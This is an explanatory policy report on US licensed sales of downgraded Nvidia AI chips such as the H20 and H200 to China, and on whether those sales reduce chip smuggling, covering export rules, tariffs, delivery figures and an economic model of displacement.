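# Licensed sales of downgraded AI chips to China as a substitute for anti-smuggling enforcement

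## Which chips are at issue, and why are they smuggled into China?

AI accelerators are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Companies use thousands of them to build and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs the ones at issue here. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the strongest of them to China, and smugglers have moved some there without one. In 2025 the US government began to license sales of less capable Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. It started with the H20, which Nvidia had cut down to meet US limits, and later added the H200, which belongs to an older generation. One argument for these sales is that a buyer who can get a good chip legally has less reason to pay a smuggler, so the sales might partly substitute for enforcement. Opponents answer that legal sales add more computing power than they displace and make the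 remaining controls harder to enforce.

### What an accelerator does

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters, and training or running it mostly involves multiplying them by data. A chip's speed at this work depends mainly on how many operations it can perform per second and on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch numbers from its memory.

In training, the chip processes many passages of text together and uses each parameter it fetches in thousands of multiplications, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), divides inference, the running of a finished model, into two steps. The model first processes the user's whole query, which also relies heavily on the chip's arithmetic speed. It then writes its answer one token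 (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token.

By a rough calculation, Nvidia's H100 can generate at most 48 tokens per second for a single user of a model with 70 billion parameters. Stored at 8 bits each, the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of them for each token. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly 140 billion operations, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it reads 4 terabytes per second, so by the same calculation it could generate 57 tokens per second. Operators narrow the gap between memory and arithmetic by answering many users at once, since one reading of the parameters then serves all of them, but IFP still treats memory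 bandwidth as the usual bottleneck.

### The controls up to April 2025

The US government told Nvidia in August 2022 that its two best chips of the time, the A100 and the H100, needed a licence for China. General rules followed on 7 October. They came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes, licenses and enforces US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

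- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, came to 4,800 or more.

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 15,832. For most applications BIS adopted a presumption of denial.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the connection between chips while keeping the computing speed high. In their timeline of the controls for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus, Burke and Benson date the first such product, the A800, to November 2022 and the second, the H800, to March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its best-known models largely on H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally.

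BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection test because Nvidia had designed around it, according to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The new rule kept the processing score and added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Weaker chips fell under a lighter, expedited procedure, starting at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery.

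Nvidia responded with the H20, whose 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second give it a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) published the specifications three weeks after the rule and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". It also reported that one of the new chips ran language models over 20 per cent faster than the banned H100. The rough calculation above gives the H20 nearly the same advantage, because BIS had limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth.

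That omission mattered more as inference grew in importance. By early 2025 developers were using inference to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering, as IFP pointed out that April in a paper urging BIS to stop H20 sales to China. By then, three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent) had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed, would also need a licence. According to the filing in which Nvidia (2025) disclosed the decision, the government was concerned that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and afterwards it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

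### How the chips compare

Published figures for these chips are easy to misread because manufacturers often quote a "sparse" speed. This speed assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications, which works only when the model's parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern. The "dense" speed, which BIS uses in its thresholds, assumes no skipping and is half as high. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a sparse figure. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) compared that figure with the H20's dense speed of 296 trillion and concluded that the H200 was 13 times as fast. When dense speeds are used for both chips, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast.

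All speeds in the table are dense. The speeds for the H100, H200 and B300 match SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and its companion pages on the other two chips, while the B200's speed is derived from Nvidia's specification for an eight-chip server. The fourth column converts speed into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the 8-bit speed of one H100. The legal status is as of early December 2026. Nvidia had voluntarily stopped its sales to China by then, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

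| Chip | Generation | 8-bit speed, dense (trillion operations per second) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Legal status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, cut down | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | Licence required since April 2025; some granted from August 2025 |
| H100 | Hopper | 1,979 | 1.0 | 3.35 | Licence required since August 2022 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 1.0 | 4.8 | Licence required; some granted from February 2026 |
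| B200 | Blackwell | 4,500 | 2.3 | 8.0 | Licence required; not licensed for sale |
| B300 | Blackwell | 4,500 | 2.3 | 8.0 | Licence required; not licensed for sale |

"Downgraded" covers two quite different products here. The H20 is weak for training but good for inference. The H200 is Nvidia's best chip of the previous generation, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 1.4 times its memory bandwidth. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as the H200, but it costs more, and a buyer with money can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them. IFP estimated in December 2025 that the H200 delivered about 70 per cent of the B300's training speed per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. On these figures, a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster for roughly 50 per cent more money.

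H100-equivalents can understate the performance of Blackwell chips, however. Unlike the Hopper generation, Blackwells can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the B300 does three times as fast as with 8-bit numbers. At the end of 2025, IFP found no developer using 4-bit calculation to train models at scale. If developers learn to do this, an H200 will be a poorer substitute for a smuggled B300 than the table suggests.

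### Why and how smugglers bring them in

Demand for smuggled chips comes from a shortage of good legal ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, cites American chips' better performance, larger supply and more mature software. Of 22 notable models with known hardware that Chinese developers had built on their own by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. IFP put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of US production in 2025. It also rated the H200 about 32 per cent faster than that year's best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 50 per cent more memory bandwidth.

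These comparisons are becoming outdated. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market when the first licensed H200s reached customers there in August 2026. Some buyers who had no good alternative in 2024 may have one now, which would lower demand for smuggled chips regardless of what Washington licenses.

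In the basic scheme, a front company in a third country buys the chips in its own name, as if for its own use. The chips then go on to China, where dealers resell them on what is called the grey market. The step at which chips leave their declared buyer or country is called diversion. Third countries are useful to smugglers because the licence requirement depends on the destination and the customer. Under the 2023 rule, a local company in much of the world could buy an H100 without a licence, provided that no company headquartered in China was party to the deal. Smugglers use front companies to hide the Chinese company's involvement. CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. The range is wide because people outside the trade can observe little of it.

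Sending a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks US law, whether the chip leaves from the United States or a third country, and US prosecutors have brought criminal cases over H100s and H200s. The 2022 rule also requires a licence for transfers within China, but American investigators cannot work freely there, and the lack of an American licence does not generally make resale illegal under Chinese law. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, many with photographs. Such open advertising suggests that the sellers had little fear of the police, though it does not prove that the sales were legal.

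Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 in 2025, apparently to promote domestic products, so a chip can be legal to export from the United States but illegal to import into China. Authorities in countries that chips pass through on the way to China may have to rely on other laws. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

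Enforcement therefore has to catch a chip before it reaches China, whether at the sale, in a third country or in transit. After that, the buyer runs little legal risk and the United States has few ways to get the chip back. Licensed sales would affect the Chinese customer's willingness to buy smuggled chips, which enforcement cannot reach.

### Two forms of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that less smuggled computing power reaches China with licensed sales than would without them. The displacement ratio is the amount of smuggled computing power that buyers forgo for each unit of licensed computing power they receive, and the weak form is true if this ratio is above zero. In a hypothetical case, Chinese companies receive 100,000 licensed H200s and therefore forgo 20,000 smuggled H100s. Each chip counts as one H100e, so the ratio is 0.2. Smuggling has fallen, but China has 80,000 H100e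 more than it would have had without the sales.

The strong form of the claim is that sales can replace enforcement, so the United States could license downgraded chips, spend less on inspections and prosecutions, and still deny China what the controls are meant to deny it. This requires much more than a ratio above zero. Demand for smuggled chips would have to fall so far that few customers turned to smugglers even once smuggling was safer. It would also have to fall for Blackwell chips, which no licence covers, as well as for the chips on sale.

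IFP's projections of Chinese computing power rely on the same distinction. IFP assumed that China would have no need to smuggle Blackwell chips if it could buy them legally, but that some smuggling of Blackwells would continue if only the H200 were sold legally. These are reasonable assumptions, not findings. The second is compatible with the weak form but counts against the strong form. How much smuggling the H200 could displace depends on how many buyers would accept it in place of a Blackwell.

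## On what terms has the United States licensed sales, and how many chips have arrived?

A licensed chip can replace a smuggled one only once it reaches a Chinese buyer, which requires a US export licence and China's permission to import it. Since July 2025, the United States has approved far more chips than China has admitted. By the summer of 2026, BIS had licensed about $10 billion of H200 sales, but very few of the chips had left for China.

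### The H20 and the 15 per cent deal

In July 2025, three months after stopping H20 sales, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that BIS would grant licences to resume them. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes a quiet reversal, though little had changed legally, since the H20 still needed a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China chips well below Nvidia's best would keep Chinese developers attached to American technology.

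In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for the licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same terms for a comparable chip, the MI308. BIS began issuing licences that month, but Nvidia told investors at the end of August that the government had published no regulation to put the 15 per cent into effect.

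Nvidia thought it could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if political conditions allowed. It sold about $50 million worth, and a 15 per cent share of that is $7.5 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors. At the end of July, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over claims that the H20 contained hidden features for tracking or disabling it. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and regulators later blocked its import. The H20 deal therefore supplied very few licensed chips to buyers who might otherwise have turned to smugglers.

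### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the sales. This was a much better offer for the buyers than the H20.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. The rule covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second (TB/s). The H200 qualifies, with a score of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. AMD's MI325X is just under the score limit. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a score of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8.0 TB/s.

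BIS now reviews license applications for chips within these limits case by case, instead of presuming that it will deny them. It can still refuse an application, and the exporter has to meet four conditions.

One condition is a cap on volume. China may receive at most half as many units of each chip as customers have bought for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that this would allow 850,000 H200s, more than twice the computing power that Chinese factories were expected to produce that year. CNAS reached the number in three steps:

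1. It started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and judged that two million of them were H200s.
2. It assumed that 85 per cent of these, or 1.7 million, had gone to American customers, because the United States had about that share of the world's AI computing power outside China.
3. It halved the result.

Both inputs are rough, so the true ceiling could be well above or below 850,000. But it is unlikely to rise much, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips and order few H200s.

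An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export and confirm that they match the licence application. This guards against an exporter understating a chip's performance.

The exporter must then certify that no prohibited organisation will have access to the chips. Prohibited organisations include military bodies and companies on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. BIS usually refuses these licences. Because companies can use chips over the internet, the exporter must also describe how its customer screens users and disclose any remote users from countries of concern. CNAS doubts that anyone can verify such statements inside China.

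The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them. CNAS considers this almost impossible to do credibly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging lines as Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which has roughly 60 per cent of the market for the memory these chips use, had already sold its entire 2026 output. An exporter could avoid the problem by selling H200s it already had in stock, but newly made ones would compete with Blackwells for the same factories. Buyers in allied countries could still lose chips to China, because the condition covers only US customers.

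The conditions restrict exporters much more than they restrict the government. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration can amend it at any time or approve exports above the cap.

### How an export fee became an import tariff

The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corporation* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this ban to a small charge on the value of cargo passing through American ports. The government defended the charge as a fee for using the harbours, but the Court held that a genuine fee has to reflect the service the exporter receives, and that a percentage of the cargo's value does not.

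A 15 per cent share of H20 revenue is open to the same objection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Defenders of the deal could argue that the payments were voluntary because Nvidia and AMD agreed to them, but that argument is weak if the companies could not have obtained their licences without paying. They have a stronger argument that the Constitution's Export Clause protects only goods exported "from any State", and chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China never enter one.

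The 25 per cent arrangement uses a tax that the Constitution does allow. On 14 January 2026, the day after the BIS rule, Trump proclaimed a 25 per cent import tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips. The law behind it, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. An H200 bound for China now takes this route:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
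2. The exporter brings it into the United States and pays the tariff.
3. An American laboratory tests it.
4. The exporter ships it to China under its BIS licence.

Without the testing requirement, Nvidia could send the chip directly from Taiwan to China and owe no import duty. The tariff on a chip with a declared value of $30,000 is $7,500. The government receives a full quarter of the revenue only if the declared value equals the price the Chinese customer pays.

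CNAS thinks it plausible that charging an import duty on chips routed through the United States gets around the ban on export taxes, and calls the duty an export fee in effect. A court that looked at the duty's purpose might still treat it as a tax on exports, because the proclamation exempts chips imported for American data centres and the duty therefore falls mainly on chips that are about to leave again. Nvidia and AMD bear the cost and would be the natural plaintiffs, but they may never sue because they could lose their licences if they won.

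The tariff also gives the government a financial reason to favor the chips it covers. The H100 meets the BIS rule's technical limits, but only the H200 and the MI325X fall under both the rule and the tariff, so CNAS assumes that officials will license only those two.

### Licences and deliveries in 2026

Chinese officials began blocking the H200 the same month BIS issued its rule. According to CNAS, customs authorities reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter China, and technology companies were told to buy it only when necessary. Officials published no formal ban, and they discussed exemptions for universities and research. CNAS compares this to China's 2021 limits on fertiliser exports, which the government could tighten or relax through customs inspectors without changing any published rule.

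By May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but none had received any. By mid-July, the licensed buyers also included a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his answer covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. By then BIS had approved roughly $10 billion in H200 licences, according to the political news service Legis1. Kessler said Congress had a list of the applications and their status, but the list is confidential, so outsiders cannot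 tell how much each company may buy.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s within a few weeks, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports. China had approved the imports case by case. James adds that the United States licensed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A company with the full allowance had therefore brought in about a tenth of it.

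Most of the remaining chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 90,000 of them would need up to 63 megawatts, plus power for cooling and the rest of the servers. A company whose licensed chips are in storage has as much reason to buy smuggled ones as it had before.

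*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late August Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China. But on 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. This is the latest sales figure as of early December 2026. Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast again included no sales of these products to China, but that this time the company had stopped shipping them.

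AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. China's import limits are one likely reason, since most additional chips would have joined those already waiting outside the mainland. Pressure in Washington may be another. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's China business then drew more scrutiny because of revelations about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

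The published figures mix dollars with numbers of chips. The table converts the dollar amounts at an assumed price of $30,000 per H200.

| Measure | Date | Reported figure | Number of H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling under the BIS rule | January 2026 | 850,000 chips (CNAS estimate) | 850,000 |
| US licences approved | July 2026 | About $10 billion | About 330,000 |
| Purchases China might permit | July 2026 | Possibly fewer than 200,000 chips | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
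| Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | About 80,000 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | Early November 2026 | About 600,000 chips | 600,000 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. It comes from two unnamed people whom Reuters quoted in a report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If Nvidia had earned its $2.4 billion on those 600,000 chips, it would have charged $4,000 each. Chinese companies pay far more for weaker hardware. The same report says ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export limits. At list price, these cost more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each.

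Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sale of many of the chips in Hong Kong, and BIS may have approved more licences after July. The sources may also have overestimated the stock. Nvidia's sales figure is the safer guide to deliveries, but it may overstate how many chips reached the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the figure may include chips held in Hong Kong warehouses. One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Unless many smaller buyers went unreported, tens of thousands of licensed chips probably reached the mainland.

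### Why Beijing restricts chips its companies want

Chinese companies want the H200 because demand for AI is growing quickly and domestic chips do not yet match the H200 for training. Their government also has to consider what happens if the supply stops, as it did for the H20 in April 2025. A company that built its systems around Nvidia's chips and software would be exposed to the next interruption.

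The Chinese government also wants customers for domestic chipmakers. Orders help a company such as Huawei pay for new production, and customers who use its chips find faults and write software for them. An individual buyer has little reason to consider this, because Nvidia's chips are better and one buyer's order makes little difference to Huawei. But if every large company chooses Nvidia, Huawei loses most of its market. Import limits prevent this by making all of them buy some domestic chips.

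The way China has rationed the H200 fits this explanation. In July 2026, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. For inference, officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors. The government was letting in the foreign chip for the work that domestic chips do worst and keeping the rest of the market for its own manufacturers. This may also explain why regulators blocked the H20 altogether, since that chip is useful mainly for inference.

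Security concerns also complicate the argument that legal sales can support enforcement. CNAS suggests that BIS could require exported chips to report their location, so that officials could see when one had moved to a military site or a restricted country, and adds that Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. But China's internet regulator complained in 2025 about chips reporting their position to an American company, so China may be less willing to admit licensed chips the more they help the United States detect diversion.

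According to CNAS, informal limits also gave China bargaining leverage before a Trump–Xi summit then planned for April 2026, and they allow China to cut off American imports once domestic chips are good enough. The Chinese ministries responsible did not answer Reuters' questions, so observers have to infer these motives from officials' actions. The best evidence for the industrial motive is that officials treat training and inference differently, which neither security nor bargaining would require.

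China's limits could therefore loosen if its companies fell behind because they lacked computing power, or tighten as Huawei's chips improved. American licensing policy does not directly control either development.

### Since the Shenzhen meeting

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November 2026 and told Fox News while there that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when it would have something better (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). His term ends in January 2029, so the decision may fall to his successor. On 30 November, Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026) reported that he had ruled out such sales. The two statements are compatible if the later one describes present policy. Chinese buyers still have no licensed source of Blackwell chips.

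A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November will probably matter more to these buyers. Chinese companies had been using advanced chips in foreign data centres over the internet, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop them from using such arrangements to get around the controls on physical shipments.

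An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. BIS adds up the chips at separate sites if they operate as one system. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The law firm thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

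The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

These changes do not alter the terms for H200 sales to China, but they could increase demand for the chip. Chinese companies that lose access to foreign data centres will need to replace that computing power, and some may seek licensed H200s while others turn to smugglers. The changes also make it harder to use licensed chips outside the mainland. Hong Kong lacks the electricity for them, and a data centre in a third country would now need a licence to run more than about 760 H200s for Chinese companies.

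Congress may also change the terms. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act has entered negotiations over the annual defence bill. The act would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips bound for China, including licences that BIS had decided to approve.

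## Why would legal sales reduce smuggling?

A Chinese company that buys a licensed Nvidia chip also gets Nvidia's service and support. A smuggler can supply a faster Blackwell chip, but at a marked-up price and without that support. When a company settles for the licensed chip, smugglers lose a customer and smuggling becomes less profitable.

### What the buyer has to weigh

The main drawback of smuggled chips is that Nvidia services only authorised products. When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that B200s were widely available in China, Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products was technically and financially inefficient for this reason (BNN Bloomberg 2025). Large clusters lose chips to faults all the time, so an operator who cannot get replacements from Nvidia has to buy spares in advance.

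Smugglers have partly made up for this. Lee and Li, in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, describe vendors who advertised B200s on TikTok and RedNote and offered testing and after-sales support. They usually sold complete servers with the software already installed.

A buyer of smuggled chips runs little legal risk inside China but may lose a deposit if officials stop the shipment, and a large company with business abroad also has to consider American sanctions. China's own import limits can add to the risk, and had done so for the H200 by early 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* put the price of a smuggled eight-chip server at about $330,000. Some companies were considering these servers because licensed H200s were stuck at the border, so for them, at least, a smuggled H200 was an acceptable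 replacement for a licensed one.

### How the prices compare

A B200 is faster than an H200, so the useful comparison is price per unit of computing power. For training, that mainly means the price per petaFLOP/s (a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second). For inference, it mainly means the price per unit of memory bandwidth.

At reported prices, licensed H200s cost about as much per unit of computing power as smuggled B200s, while H20s cost about three times as much. In July 2025 a smuggled server with eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $490,000), which Lee and Li describe as a 50 per cent markup. The Institute for Progress (IFP) rates such a server at 36 petaFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, so the buyer paid $11,700 to $13,600 per petaFLOP/s. Chinese customers could reportedly order licensed H200s at $27,000 each, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for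 China Mean Fewer* (2026). Eight provide 16 petaFLOP/s for $216,000, or $13,500 per petaFLOP/s. Eight H20s at $11,500 each provide only 2.4 petaFLOP/s, or about $39,000 per petaFLOP/s.

These figures make the licensed H200 look about as cheap as the smuggled B200 because the H200 price covers only the chips, while the B200 price covers a whole server. H20 prices can help estimate the cost of the rest of the server. TrendForce (2025) reports that a distributor was asking 1.25 million yuan, about $175,000, for an H20 model in July 2025. If that was the usual eight-chip server, the chips accounted for $92,000, leaving about $83,000 for the other hardware and the distributor's margin. The H200 belongs to the same generation and needs a similar server, so a complete licensed system might cost about $299,000.

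| Eight-chip system | Price | Date of price | Price per petaFLOP/s (8-bit) | Price per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled B200 server | $420,000–490,000 | July 2025 | $11,700–13,600 | $6,600–7,700 |
| Licensed H200, chips only | $216,000 | Early 2026 | $13,500 | $5,600 |
| Licensed H200 with estimated server | $299,000 | Mixed | $18,700 | $7,800 |
| Smuggled H200 server | $330,000 | Early 2026 | $20,600 | $8,600 |
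| Legal H20, chips only | $92,000 | 2025 | $38,900 | $2,900 |
| Legal H20 server | $175,000 | July 2025 | $73,900 | $5,500 |

The H20 and B200 servers make the cleanest comparison because their prices are from the same month. The legal H20 cost five to six times as much as the smuggled B200 per unit of arithmetic speed, which matters for training models, but 17 to 29 per cent less per unit of memory bandwidth, which matters for running them. It could therefore compete with smuggled chips for inference, but hardly for training. Security experts cited the H20's strength at inference when they urged Commerce Secretary Lutnick to stop its sale. California Insider's *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips* quotes their letter as saying that for inference the H20 "outperforms even the H100". A licensed chip has to be useful to replace a smuggled one, but the more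 useful it is, the more its sale adds to what Chinese companies can do.

The H200 is a closer substitute for a B200. Including the server, a licensed H200 costs about 50 per cent more than a smuggled B200 per unit of arithmetic speed, but nearly the same per unit of memory bandwidth. At the middle of the B200 price range, a company training models would have to expect to lose about a third of its smuggled servers, through seizure or through breakdowns without Nvidia's support, before licensed H200s became cheaper. For inference, which depends more on memory bandwidth, an expected loss of about 9 per cent would be enough.

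Specifications do not always predict real performance, but one benchmark gives a similar result for inference. Nvidia found that a B200 had 4.3 times the inference performance of an H200 when both used 8-bit numbers without a large high-speed network. IFP reduces this advantage to 1.7 times after adjusting for the B200's higher price. A smuggler's 50 per cent markup would reduce it to about 1.1 times.

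Small price gaps in the table mean little because the H200 prices are at least six months newer than the B200 price, which may have risen or fallen since. It is also unclear whether the $27,000 includes the 25 per cent fee. *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes the fee as a quarter of each sale, which suggests that Nvidia pays it out of the $27,000 and keeps $20,250. But TechInsights thought supply was tight enough for Nvidia to pass the fee on by raising its prices. If the fee is added to the $27,000, each chip costs the customer $33,750 and the estimated server price rises to about $353,000, more than the smuggled H200 server. The fee that brings in revenue for the US government may therefore also mean that legal sales displace fewer smuggled chips.

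### What lost customers do to the smuggler

A smuggler who sells a B200 server for $420,000 to $490,000 at a 50 per cent markup has between $140,000 and $163,000 to cover middlemen, transport and seized shipments, and keeps the rest as profit.

Suppose a smuggler buys servers at $300,000, spends $70,000 moving each one, and loses one in ten to the authorities. The smuggler pays for ten servers to deliver nine, so each delivered server costs about $411,000. If it sells for $450,000, the profit is about $39,000. If enough customers switch to licensed chips to push the price down 10 per cent, to $405,000, the smuggler loses money on every sale.

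The same example shows why enforcement might still be necessary alongside legal sales. If the authorities cut back inspections and caught only one server in fifty, the cost of a delivered server would fall to about $378,000, and the smuggler could again profit by selling at $405,000. A cut in enforcement can therefore lower smugglers' costs enough to offset the revenue they lose to legal sales.

A lower price also attracts new customers, and some of the chips that former customers no longer want will go to companies that could not afford them before. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, a study of the ivory trade, give a formula for this. Adapted to chips, it is:

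Reduction in smuggled chips = L × s ÷ (s + d)

L is the number of licensed chips sold to buyers who would otherwise have bought smuggled ones. For each $1,000 drop in the grey-market price, smugglers supply s fewer chips and other buyers purchase d more.

Suppose 100,000 H200s are sold under license, and 40,000 of them go to companies that would otherwise have bought the same number of smuggled chips. Suppose also that for each $1,000 drop in the price of smuggled chips, smugglers bring in 6,000 fewer (s) and new customers buy 2,000 more (d). The price then has to fall by $5,000 before supply and demand balance again. Smugglers bring in 30,000 fewer chips, and new customers buy the other 10,000 that the former customers gave up. If the smuggled chips are H100s or H200s, the displacement ratio is 30,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.3.

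In their version of the model, Hsiang and Sekar assume that each legal sale removes one unit of black-market demand, so L equals total legal sales. That would overstate L for chips, because some licensed chips go to companies that would otherwise have bought from Huawei or gone without. How far L falls below total legal sales depends largely on how well the licensed chip substitutes for the smuggled one. For a company that wants to train a large model, an H20 is a poor substitute for a smuggled chip, so L would be close to zero however many H20s were sold. An H200 could replace a smuggled H100 almost exactly, and a smuggled B200 for some purposes.

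Smugglers who have already paid for their stock will sell it even at a lower price, so s may be small at first. It should grow once they have to decide whether to order more.

### Is demand too large for sales to satisfy?

Opponents of the sales reply that Chinese companies want so much computing power that they will use both licensed and smuggled chips. In the formula, this means a large d, with many companies waiting to buy at just below the current grey-market price and quickly replacing any customers the smugglers lose.

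The reported orders support this view. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. It estimated that the BIS rule would allow between 787,000 and one million, so at least half of the orders would have gone unfilled even if the United States and China had approved every chip under the cap. Two million chips at $27,000 each would cost $54 billion, similar to TechInsights' estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion for unconstrained Chinese demand. Chinese buyers had also acquired smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

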